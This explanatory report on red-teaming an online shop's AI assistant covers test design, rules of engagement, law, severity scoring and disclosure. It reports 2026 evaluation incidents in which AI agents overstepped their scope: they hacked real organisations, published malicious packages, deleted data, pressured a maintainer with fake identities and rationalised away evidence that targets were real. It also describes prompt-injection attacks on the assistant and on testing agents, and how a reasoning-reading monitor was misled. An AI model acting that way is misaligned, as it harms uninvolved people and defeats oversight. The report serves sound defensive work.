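Laboratories need a common test format before they can compare results. Singapore gave the other institutes written labelling guides and a calculator that computed scores the same way for everyone. Singapore also kept the automated judgements off the main labelling sheet so they wouldn't influence the human labellers. The institutes also had to decide how to count tasks that failed for technical reasons. If one laboratory counted such a task as unsafe and another left it out, their scores would differ even if the agent had behaved identically.

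They also need common names for attacks. Microsoft's team uses MITRE's ATLAS where it can, along with ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attack techniques. This lets a web specialist and a model specialist describe different stages of one attack in shared terms. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that any single framework may be too restrictive, and invite others to use only the parts of theirs that fit. The Coalition for Secure AI, whose aims Radanliev wanted to put into practice, also promotes common standards.

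Access to the target is harder to share. If the shop invited three teams to test its assistant, each would need the same model version, tools and permissions, and the shop would have to reset the accounts between tests. Otherwise, one team might succeed only because it tested an older version. The shop could record which version each team used in a signed log. It could also give the teams a copy with invented customers, but it would have to reproduce the permissions and payment checks accurately, or the teams might miss the most important flaws.

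### People and automated tools compared

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares automated and manual attacks on the same set of challenges. Automated attacks had a higher success rate on most of them, and generally did better on those that required systematic search or pattern matching. Manual attacks sometimes did better on challenges that required creative reasoning. If more skilled attackers were more likely to write scripts, skill would explain part of the difference.

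In FAR.AI's test of Grok 4.5, the human expert's jailbreaks were universal far more often than those assembled at random from the same techniques. However, random assembly is a very basic form of automation. Search methods such as PAIR and TAP use the target's replies to refine their prompts, so the result doesn't show that an expert would beat them by a similar margin.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why even a direct comparison between people and automated tools is difficult. Contestants range from experts to beginners, and some send the same message repeatedly, so the average contestant is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do. Automated tools also often make many more attempts than people. A tool that needs 1,000 cheap attempts to find a flaw has a success rate of 0.1%, compared with 10% for a person who needs ten, but the tool might still find the flaw sooner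 and for less money.

A fairer test would give people, tools and mixed teams the same budget, time and access, then count the distinct serious flaws each group found. Microsoft's experience suggests a mixed team would do well. Bullwinkel and colleagues say PyRIT helped their testers find important vulnerabilities faster, but they give no timings and had no comparison group. In the meantime, the shop could have its testers work out an attack by hand and then use a tool to vary and repeat it.

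### Testing before there is a model to attack

All these comparisons assume that the system already exists. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that red teaming should start earlier and cover more than technical attacks on a finished model. It traces the practice back to the war games of the nineteenth-century Prussian army, which were meant to test a plan before anyone acted on it. By that standard, a team that only tries to jailbreak a finished model has skipped the most important questions.

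The paper divides an AI system's life into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, a team would ask whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. At retirement, it would check what happens to stored data and to anything that still depends on the old system. Lawyers, policy specialists and people who know the business would join the technical testers, because each might notice a different bad assumption.

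At the shop, someone on the support staff could have asked during design why the assistant needed to read one customer's ticket while answering another customer. Removing that access then would have been easy and would have prevented the kettle attack. A tester who found the same flaw a week before launch might have faced the kind of pressure that Ren and colleagues describe.

The argument about timing is therefore convincing. It is less clear how to judge whether such a broad exercise has worked. A penetration tester can show that an attack produced a refund, but a committee that questions the shop's assumptions may produce only a list of worries. The paper presents no trial of its framework, and it acknowledges that the work would be hard to coordinate and that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to AI. The shop could hold a review early and still commission a penetration test of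 the finished assistant.

Neither would show the shop how often ordinary customers run into a problem. *Reality Check* proposes using red teaming to find failures and field testing to measure how common they are in normal use.

### The costs of adding testers

More testers produce more duplicates. Dziemian and colleagues removed identical messages aimed at the same model and scenario, but a message that differed by a single character would still have counted as new. Some contestants also used one strategy repeatedly, which distorted the comparison between strategies. The shop could end up paying somebody to read 50 reports of the same flaw.

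Skill also varies widely, and a few skilled contestants appear to have disproportionately influenced the later contest's results. A low success rate in an open contest may mean that the target is secure or that few good attackers tried it. Prizes can attract better attackers, but they also affect what people look for. In 2025, Gray Swan rewarded contestants for how many successful attacks they found and how quickly they found them, which gave them a reason to repeat something that worked.

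Confidentiality limits how much outsiders can check. Dziemian and colleagues gave each AI company the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and gave the full data to the British and American institutes. They published the test environment but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models. Other researchers can use the environment to test their own attacks, but they have to ask the organisers if they want to run the full set against a new model. Publishing everything would have made the results easier to verify, but it would also have given working attacks to anyone who wanted them.

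Testers can also suffer from the material they see. Most of the companies in the interviews offered no formal psychological support. At one, managers gradually moved the testing of pornographic output from men to women, partly because they thought women were less likely to quit. Microsoft's team says testers need to be able to step away from disturbing work and get mental health support.

Sharing the work can spread this harm, since a second person has to look at whatever the first one found. One interviewee felt partly responsible for the harm to colleagues. Automated labelling could reduce how much harmful content people have to see, but another interviewee pointed out that somebody first has to label examples of it to train the tool.

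## How is a test kept within its limits?

A badly run test can harm people who never agreed to take part. Suppose the shop's testers put the kettle ticket into the live system, and the assistant e-mails a real customer's order to an outside address. The testers have proved the flaw, but they have also leaked the customer's data. An assistant that could only write replies would probably have produced nothing worse than a bad answer, but an agent can carry out the ticket's instruction, and testers can't always predict which action it will take.

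The attacking tool may also be an agent. Unlike a suite that only replays stored messages, an agent looks for its own route to its goal, and that route may run through computers outside the agreed scope. In 2026, several AI companies and a government institute discovered that agents in their tests had taken such routes.

### Evaluations that reached real systems

The evaluators tested how well the models could hack by having them break into simulated networks and retrieve a flag, with the safeguards that normally block such work switched off. These were not penetration tests of products, so the results don't show whether any product is secure. The evaluations are relevant here because a testing agent has much the same job and has to stay within its scope.

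In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. All six runs used an environment from Irregular, an outside testing firm. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

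In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model reached a database with several hundred rows of that company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything.

Anthropic's search had also missed some runs. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and reported that the model in the mistaken-name case had deleted records as well as copying them. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

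Other companies had the same problem with the same supplier. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular said that none of this was a "sandbox escape", meaning no model had broken out of a sealed environment. According to Willison (2026), Google has since confirmed that its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May during another Irregular test. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that Irregular's published findings didn't give the total number of incidents, so there may be more than the known cases.

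The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

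The overall figure of 10 in 122 runs combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The 21% rate is a poor guide to other tests because it comes from a single exercise and the runs weren't independent. One agent left public instructions that later agents found and used.

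METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in its evaluations. Anthropic's experience suggests waiting for the full scan before concluding that no such hacking occurred.

### Why telling the agent to stay inside isn't enough

Anthropic first blamed mostly operational problems. The models had been misinformed about the internet, so they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. After more analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had also shown biased reasoning, explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued the flag recklessly.

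The main evidence comes from reruns that started the models at points in the original transcripts, with some details changed. Mythos 5 kept attacking when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was not a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, an older model, was much less likely to continue when the transcript contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third model had stopped on its own in the original run but carried on in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

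AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the AISI case on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 continued even after it repeatedly received information that its targets were real people with no part in the test. In replays from one point in the transcript, it began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% doesn't mean that most full runs would lead to an attack, because Anthropic chose a point shortly before the run went wrong, or at least one from which it could.

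AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues wrote that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions appeared to pose very little risk, or did so only in artificial scenarios, but that judgement is now out of date for agents whose task is to attack something.

A careless penetration test could repeat the three mistakes made around the models: nobody checked the environment, a fictional name belonged to a real company, and nobody read the logs in time. The shop shouldn't conclude that its assistant is likely to start hacking strangers, because nobody has asked it to break into anything and Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

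### What the rules of engagement must settle

Sinha and colleagues recommend that, before a test starts, the team work out how much each AI asset is worth and how likely an attacker is to exploit it. The client and testers can use the answers to decide which actions to forbid. The table gives rules the shop might adopt. A staging copy is a working duplicate of the system, separate from the one customers use.

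| Matter | A possible rule for the shop's test |
|---|---|
| Permission | Written consent from the shop, the model's provider, and the payment and e-mail services, naming the accounts the testers will use |
| System | A staging copy, followed by a short list of approved checks on the live assistant |
| Data | Invented customers only, with e-mail addresses on a domain the testers own |
| Network | Connections to the copy, the model's API and one server that the testers control, with a block on everything else |
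| Spending | £3,000 for model calls, and £10 a day in live refunds to test accounts |
| Logging | Every message, tool call and connection, stored where no agent can alter it |
| Stopping | An automatic stop after any forbidden connection or any sight of a real customer's record; the shop or the testers can also stop the test at any time |
| Escapes | A call to the shop's security lead within an hour, and to any outsider affected within a day |

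The shop can't consent on its suppliers' behalf, so it needs a separate agreement from each. The model's provider also needs to know which accounts the attacks will come from, or it may mistake the test for abuse and suspend the shop's access.

Synthetic data (invented records) protects customers only if the records don't match anything real. A made-up e-mail address may belong to somebody, just as the fictional company's name did. If the testers use addresses at a domain they own, any message leaked to those addresses will go to them.

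Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the most detailed guidance on network limits, written for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the test environment should connect only to the model's API, and the testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, offline and under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. These practices don't bind organisations that pay to use an ordinary model, but they would suit any test that uses an attacking agent.

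Anthropic also wants every prompt to list the permitted targets and actions, and to phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if somebody misconfigures the network. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and may encourage the agent to treat whatever it finds as part of the test. Testers should confirm that the task has a solution within scope. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it had to go out of scope to succeed, although agents misbehaved in correctly configured runs too.

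Spending caps are necessary because the suite and the target both use paid models. If a suite makes 5,000 attempts of 20 messages each, and the target costs 2p per message, the target's replies alone cost £2,000. The attacking model and the judge add to the bill. The provider should enforce the cap on the account, because a limit written into the suite won't help if somebody takes the key and uses it elsewhere. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR and used a substantial amount of its credit with a model provider.

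Logs help to limit damage only if something checks them during the test. AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, but AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran. The alert came on the 28th from general security monitoring, which had picked up unusual traffic. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the old incidents, it found that one that read the models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Such reasoning can't mislead a check that compares each connection with a list of permitted addresses.

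Controls should stop a forbidden action before it takes effect. Anthropic's new monitor blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI didn't have such a monitor in July, but within an hour of being alerted it had ended every run and isolated the machines, because its staff had the authority to stop the evaluation. The shop's rules should name someone with the same authority who will be available throughout the test.

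The contact list also has to be ready before anything goes wrong. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, but three days later it still hadn't reached one of those organisations. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had contacted. If the shop's test leaked a real customer's details, the shop would generally have 72 hours to inform the regulator under UK data protection law.

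AISI staff now have to justify internet access case by case, and AISI is adding real-time monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

### A safe copy or a faithful one

Most of these rules are easier to follow on a staging copy, but the testers can't test anything the shop replaces to make the copy safe. A dummy payment service that accepts every refund won't show whether the real one enforces the £50 limit. A copy with 40 help pages instead of 4,000 will retrieve different documents, so a planted page might reach the model in the copy but not in the live system, or the reverse.

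AISI faced the same choice and allowed internet access, because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models but, by its own account, didn't reassess it quickly enough as models improved.

The shop could keep the real model version, permissions and payment rules in its copy and replace only the last step, sending approved refunds and outgoing e-mails to the testers' server. This setup preserves nearly everything an attacker would have to overcome. The testers could then repeat a few successful attacks on the live assistant, using their own accounts and small sums.

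The shop should run the kettle attack only on the copy. It works by reaching other customers' sessions, so a live test would put real people's data at risk. The shop could restrict the planted ticket to test accounts, but that would change the retrieval permissions the attack is meant to test.

Realism also makes it harder for an attacking agent to recognise the test's limits on its own. Evaluators fill simulated networks with convincing details, so a system that looks real may still be a legitimate target. A more realistic simulation therefore needs a firmer network boundary.

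### When the target manipulates the tester

A testing agent reads web pages, files and error messages from its target, any of which may contain instructions. T Y and Nath (2026) warn in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* that an adversary could manipulate such an agent and use it against unintended targets. They argue that existing guardrails suit these agents poorly because they were designed for chatbots. Their designers assumed that a person supervises a single exchange, the input is trustworthy and the output is only text, whereas a testing agent works through many steps on hostile input and turns its output into commands.

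Suppose a real attacker has already hidden an instruction in one of the shop's help pages. The testing agent reads the page and follows the instruction to send its notes to an outside address. Those notes may include working logins and a list of flaws that the shop hasn't fixed, so the attacker gains more than he could have got from the assistant.

Dividing the work among several agents doesn't necessarily help. T Y and Nath say single-agent designs are exposed because the same model reads the target's output and issues the commands. Multi-agent designs add messages and shared memory through which a bad instruction can spread. Testing agents do act on instructions they find. AISI's agents followed an earlier agent's public instructions, though no outsider had planted them.

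T Y and Nath studied the designs of published tools, so their survey is better evidence of where an attack could enter than of how often one would succeed. Some of those tools already have a partial defence. In PentestGPT, for example, a person checks commands before they run. For a long test, the shop could require approval only for commands that change data or use a new login, and give the agent credentials that expire when the test ends.

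### What the law allows

Penetration testing is legal because the owner of the system has agreed to it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. A signed agreement with the owner therefore protects the testers on the owner's systems, but not if their agent accesses someone else's computer.

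The requirement of knowledge or intent may protect a tester whose agent unexpectedly breaks into a stranger's computer. After the incidents of 2026, testers would find it harder to claim surprise, particularly if they gave an attacking agent open internet access and did not monitor it. The computer's owner might also sue, whether or not a prosecutor brought charges.

Researchers who test a public assistant without an agreement are in a weaker legal position. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are allowed to see. On that reading, using one's own account to get the shop's assistant to write something rude looks more like a breach of the shop's terms than a crime. Using a prompt injection to obtain another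 customer's order looks much more like unauthorised access, even if the researcher reports it straight away.

Terms of service are a separate risk, because AI providers commonly forbid attempts to get round their safeguards and can close a researcher's account without going to court. Permission from one company doesn't override another's terms. Anthropic and OpenAI had let AISI test their models with the safeguards off, but GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules.

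Since May 2022, the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits. Because it concerns security flaws, it may not cover someone who tests a model for bias or dangerous advice. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, as passed in 1990, has no specific defence for security research.

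In 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts for it. A company can make these promises only on its own behalf. If the shop made them to anyone who tests its assistant, the model's provider could still close a tester's account, so the shop would need the provider's agreement first.

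## What happens after a weakness is found?

Suppose the shop's tester finds that a customer whose parcel arrived safely can still get a refund by adding a line to his ticket that looks like a staff note confirming damage. The assistant sometimes mistakes it for a real one. The tester has to describe the flaw well enough for an engineer to reproduce it. The shop then has to decide how serious it is, what to change and whom to tell.

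### What the report must contain

Besides the success rate, OWASP wants findings on agents to include the steps to reproduce them. The shop's report might contain this entry:

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flaw | The assistant treats a false staff note in a customer's ticket as proof of damage |
| Configuration | The staging copy on 2 October, with the model's exact version, version 14 of the operator's instructions, and the live guardrails and permissions |
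| Steps | Place an order from a test account, open a ticket with the false note and ask for a refund |
| Observed rate | 14 refunds in 50 runs (28%), with the accounts reset each time |
| Evidence | The 14 payment records, and the messages and tool calls that led to them |
| Consequence | A loss of up to £50 per order, with no limit on the number of orders |
| Cause | The payment code checks the amount of a refund but not the reason |
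| Not tested | Notes in other languages, and several accounts working together |

The tester should distinguish what he demonstrated from what he inferred. He got 14 refunds from test accounts. He can claim that there is no limit on the number of orders only if he has checked the payment code or asked the engineers.

The cause is the most useful line in the entry for the engineer making the repair. Without it, the engineer might rewrite the operator's instructions instead of fixing the payment code. The entry also describes a working attack, so the shop should restrict who can read it until the repair is done.

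### Judging severity when the target can act

OWASP's four criteria for agents are autonomy, persistence, spread to other agents and irreversibility. The false staff note scores high on autonomy because refunds of up to £50 go through without a person approving them. It scores low on the other three because each note affects one order, no other agent is involved, and staff can cancel a refund if they notice it before the money leaves.

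The kettle attack is worse, even though a single leaked e-mail address may cost the shop less than a refund. The attacker's ticket can stay in the index for weeks and affect any customer with a similar complaint. Nobody can take back a leaked address. For flaws in retrieval, OWASP also asks whether the attack crosses a permission boundary, whether it affects one document or a shared source, and whether it can trigger an action.

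Most security teams record severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. The score depends on how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it needs, and how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. CVSS has no field for how often an attack succeeds, such as 28% of the time.

CVSS is also poorly suited to scoring some of the harms an agent can cause. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which assesses risks to healthcare systems, notes that version 3.1 has no direct way to represent an attack that runs up a large bill or traps an agent in a loop of tool calls. Assessors have to approximate, so quite different attacks get similar scores. Version 4.0 should help because it describes an attack's requirements and surroundings in more detail.

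Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems*, tested this more broadly. They used CVSS and three other schemes to score 56 attacks on language models, eight of each of seven types, and found little variation between attacks. However, three language models assigned the scores, which the researchers averaged and then checked, and averaging can hide differences. The models had reproduced the published CVSS ratings of seven out of nine known software flaws, but those ratings may have been in their training data.

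The choice of scheme can also change the rating. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rates one attack as medium under CVSS 3.1 and low under OWASP's general risk-rating method, which takes the attacker's skill into account.

### A scoring system for agents

OWASP is developing an extension to CVSS 4.0 called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates that version to March. AIVSS starts with a flaw's CVSS score and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

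```
uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
AIVSS  = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor
```

The assessor gives each of ten factors a value of 0, 0.5 or 1. The factors are autonomy, tools, reliance on natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identities, contact with other agents, and self-modification. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated it and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong ones.

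Suppose the false staff note has a CVSS score of 6.0 and the shop's factors add up to 4.5. The uplift is 4 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 1.7, which gives a score of 7.7 and moves the flaw from medium to high severity.

If staff have to approve everything the assistant does, its autonomy rating drops from 1 to 0, but the score only falls to 7.4 because autonomy is one of ten equally weighted factors. If the assessor also counts the approval step as a strong mitigation, the score falls to 4.9. The result depends heavily on that one judgement about the defences, and OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier for a strong mitigation as provisional.

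AIVSS may not separate serious flaws much better than CVSS does. Eight of OWASP's worked examples start with CVSS scores between 5.8 and 9.4 and end up with AIVSS scores between 8.9 and 10.0, and seven of them are rated critical. OWASP chose serious scenarios, so some bunching is natural. It tells users to treat scores within the same band as equal and never to average them. The formula also leaves out the measured success rate, so the shop should report that rate, 28%, next to the score.

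AIVSS is most useful for its advice on repairs. If the uplift is much larger than the original CVSS score, as when 2.1 becomes 7.1, most of the risk comes from what the agent is allowed to do. In such cases, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's tools, autonomy or memory, since patching the underlying flaw would make little difference.

### Repair without a patch

No single change to the code will stop the model from relying on false notes. Sinha and colleagues cite a discouraging precedent in image classification, where over a decade of research on altered images that fool classifiers has made little progress on making the classifiers robust. The shop can still reduce the risk in several ways, but each makes the assistant less useful.

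| Repair | What it would mean for the false staff note | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model's provider trains it to distrust such notes | The model may also distrust genuine notes, and the shop has to wait for the provider |
| Guardrail | A filter blocks tickets that seem to contain a false note | Customers who quote a real e-mail from staff may get blocked |
| Narrower permissions | The payment code limits automatic refunds | Some honest customers have to wait for staff |
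| Separating untrusted content | A model without tools reads the ticket and fills in a form, and the assistant sees only the form | The assistant misses details that don't fit the form, and each ticket costs more to process |
| Human approval | Staff approve every refund | Refunds take longer, and busy staff may approve them without reading |

Suppose a guardrail blocks 90% of false notes and 2% of genuine tickets. If the shop receives 5,000 genuine tickets a month, the guardrail will block 100 of them. An attacker who tries 22 wordings would still have about a 90% chance of getting at least one past the guardrail, if each try is independent.

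Separation is stronger against hidden instructions, because the model that reads the ticket can't issue refunds and the assistant never receives the attacker's text. But the note also contains a false claim about the parcel, so the form might still contain "damaged: yes", and the assistant would act on it. To catch the false claim, the shop needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the courier's record.

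Human approval can catch both, but reviewing 200 refunds a day at two minutes each would take almost seven hours of staff time. The shop could require approval only for unusual refunds, such as a customer's second in a month.

### Why a refund limit may be the better repair

The shop's quickest response to the tester's report would be to block the exact wording of his note. This is a reasonable stopgap if customers are already using the system, but anyone can reword the note, and the shop would need a new block for each version.

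An attacker who has placed 100 orders of £40 each from different accounts could eventually collect £4,000 in refunds if he can keep rewording his notes until they work. Suppose the payment code limits automatic refunds to one per customer per month and £300 a day across all customers, and holds anything above either limit for staff. The attacker can then get at most £300 a day before somebody looks at his requests, even if the model approves every one.

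A £300 daily limit on automatic refunds causes honest customers little inconvenience if the shop normally makes about £200 of them a day. An attacker could use up the limit on purpose, which would delay other people's refunds, so the shop should alert staff well before the total reaches £300.

Each tool needs a limit suited to the harm it can do. A refund limit doesn't stop the kettle attack, which sends e-mails, so the shop should restrict the e-mail tool to the address on the customer's account.

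### Classes of flaw and particular attacks

Once the refund limit is in place, the shop has to decide whether to close the report. The tester's attack no longer pays much, but the model still treats false notes as true. Sinha and colleagues propose recording these separately, as conventional security already does. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness, such as SQL injection, whereas CVE lists individual flaws in particular products.

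Under this proposal, the shop can close the false staff note in its assistant as one instance of indirect prompt injection, while the class stays open. The shop would then have a record of the risk it still accepts, and its engineers would know to check for the same class whenever they add a tool. The security field is already moving in this direction. The latest edition of OWASP's list for language-model applications has expanded links to CWE (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026).

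Sinha and colleagues compare the situation to Spectre, a class of processor flaws with no general fix. The industry patches specific Spectre exploits where it can, adds safeguards that make attacks harder, and relies on several layers of defence. They also compare it to the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic. The protocol is insecure by design, but too much of the internet depends on it for it to be replaced. They argued in 2025 that AI systems did not yet depend so heavily on insecure designs and that developers still had a chance to standardise on safer ones.

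The comparison is a good guide to how an organisation should manage a flaw it can't remove, but it is of little use for judging how hard the attacks are. An attacker needs to know a lot about processors to exploit Spectre, while the customer with the false note only needs to write a convincing sentence.

Deciding what counts as one instance is also harder. If the tester rewrites the note in 20 ways, counting 20 vulnerabilities would be misleading, since the same change to the payment code fixes them all. Counting the route and the missing control would make more sense. Even then, the classification doesn't address Cattell and colleagues' objection that some failures matter only as a pattern across many outputs.

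### Who should receive the report

The tester's finding involves two flaws, each the responsibility of a different company. The shop needs to fix the missing check in its payment code, and nobody else needs to know about it. The model's tendency to treat false staff notes as genuine may affect every business that rents the model, so its provider should hear about it.

Other providers may also need to know about the weakness. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, attacks that succeeded against the most resistant model often worked on all the others. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found a way to extract a model's training data and told OpenAI, which patched it. Google later released models with the same vulnerability, and Sinha and colleagues suggest that better coordination might have prevented this.

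Coordinated vulnerability disclosure normally involves one vendor, who gets time to release a patch before the researcher publishes. This works less well for a flaw that has no patch and affects many vendors. Publishing on schedule gives attackers a method that still works, but waiting for a complete fix may mean that other businesses never find out they need to limit their own assistants.

Sinha and colleagues recommend longer timelines and coordination among more of the affected parties, especially for open models. A provider can update a model it hosts, but it can't fix copies people have already downloaded. One reasonable compromise is to tell the providers everything, publish the class of attack and the recommended limits early, and hold back the working examples.

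They also want the client and testers to agree before the test on who will handle disclosure. The client should keep the testers informed and let them publish after a grace period, and the testers should follow up if they hear nothing. For the shop, the contract could make the testing firm responsible for contacting the model's provider, since the firm is more likely to know whom to ask for. If several providers are affected, a coordination centre such as CERT could contact them.

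A bug bounty may pay for the finding, depending on how the tester presents it. Bounties often exclude harmful content, so a report that shows an unapproved refund or another customer's address is more likely to qualify than one that shows a rude reply. The model's provider may still reject the refund report on the grounds that the missing approval check belongs in the shop's code. Some researchers want separate AI bounties with their own rules, but Sinha and colleagues oppose this.

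### Retesting, now and after every change

Testers should first repeat the original attack in the same configuration, then try new wordings and other routes. They should also check that honest customers can still get refunds. Even if the false note now fails all 50 times it is tried, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%.

The refund limit is much easier to verify. The tester can write a request for a second refund in the same month and send it directly to the payment code, which should pass it to staff every time. The repair has failed if the code ever pays the refund automatically.

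The shop then adds these tests to its regression tests, which check that later changes haven't brought back old faults. It should run them whenever it changes the model, the operator's instructions, the tools, the guardrails or the way the system retrieves documents. A small edit to the instructions, perhaps to make the assistant friendlier, could also make it more willing to believe customers. The shop should also run the tests on a schedule, since the provider may update the model without notice.

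The two kinds of test need different rules for passing. A single failure of the refund limit should block the release. For the model's own behaviour, the shop needs to compare rates. A rise from 4 successful attacks in 200 runs to 9 in 200 could easily be chance, so the tester should run more trials before blaming the update.

The shop should withhold some of the attacks from the people who make the repairs, and add new ones regularly. It should also revisit the attacks it set aside as harmless. For example, the trick that gets the assistant to write a poem would matter more if the assistant later gained a tool for publishing product descriptions.

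### What the law requires

The strictest new legal duties apply to companies that develop the most powerful models. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, this duty took effect on 2 August 2025 and includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Providers must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*.

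A provider can follow an approved code of practice to help show that it complies. The code is voluntary, but under Article 55, a provider that follows neither a code nor a European harmonised standard must show that it complies in another adequate way. According to the compliance website gpaisafeguards-com.pages.dev, the Code of Practice for these models was finished on 10 July 2025, and a grace period on enforcement ended on 2 August 2026.

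Illinois has gone further than other US states on audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law's strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have similar safety laws but don't require an independent audit. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

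An audit differs from a penetration test. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, including its own published safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its defences against them, but the Act doesn't require anyone to attack the model. A developer could therefore pass with a fairly modest testing programme if it described the programme honestly and followed it.

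The auditor has some protection from pressure. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

These state laws also cover much larger harms than any in the shop's report. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes all three as focused on frontier models and the most severe harms. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. If an assistant leaked every customer's address, the damage would be disastrous for the shop but probably far below that threshold.

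The shop only rents its model, so neither Article 55 nor the Illinois audit applies to it. But UK data protection law requires the shop to keep customers' data appropriately secure and to test that security regularly where appropriate. If the shop handles card data itself, the payment card industry's security standard may also require a yearly penetration test. The model provider's audit can't meet either obligation, because it doesn't cover the shop's permissions or payment code.
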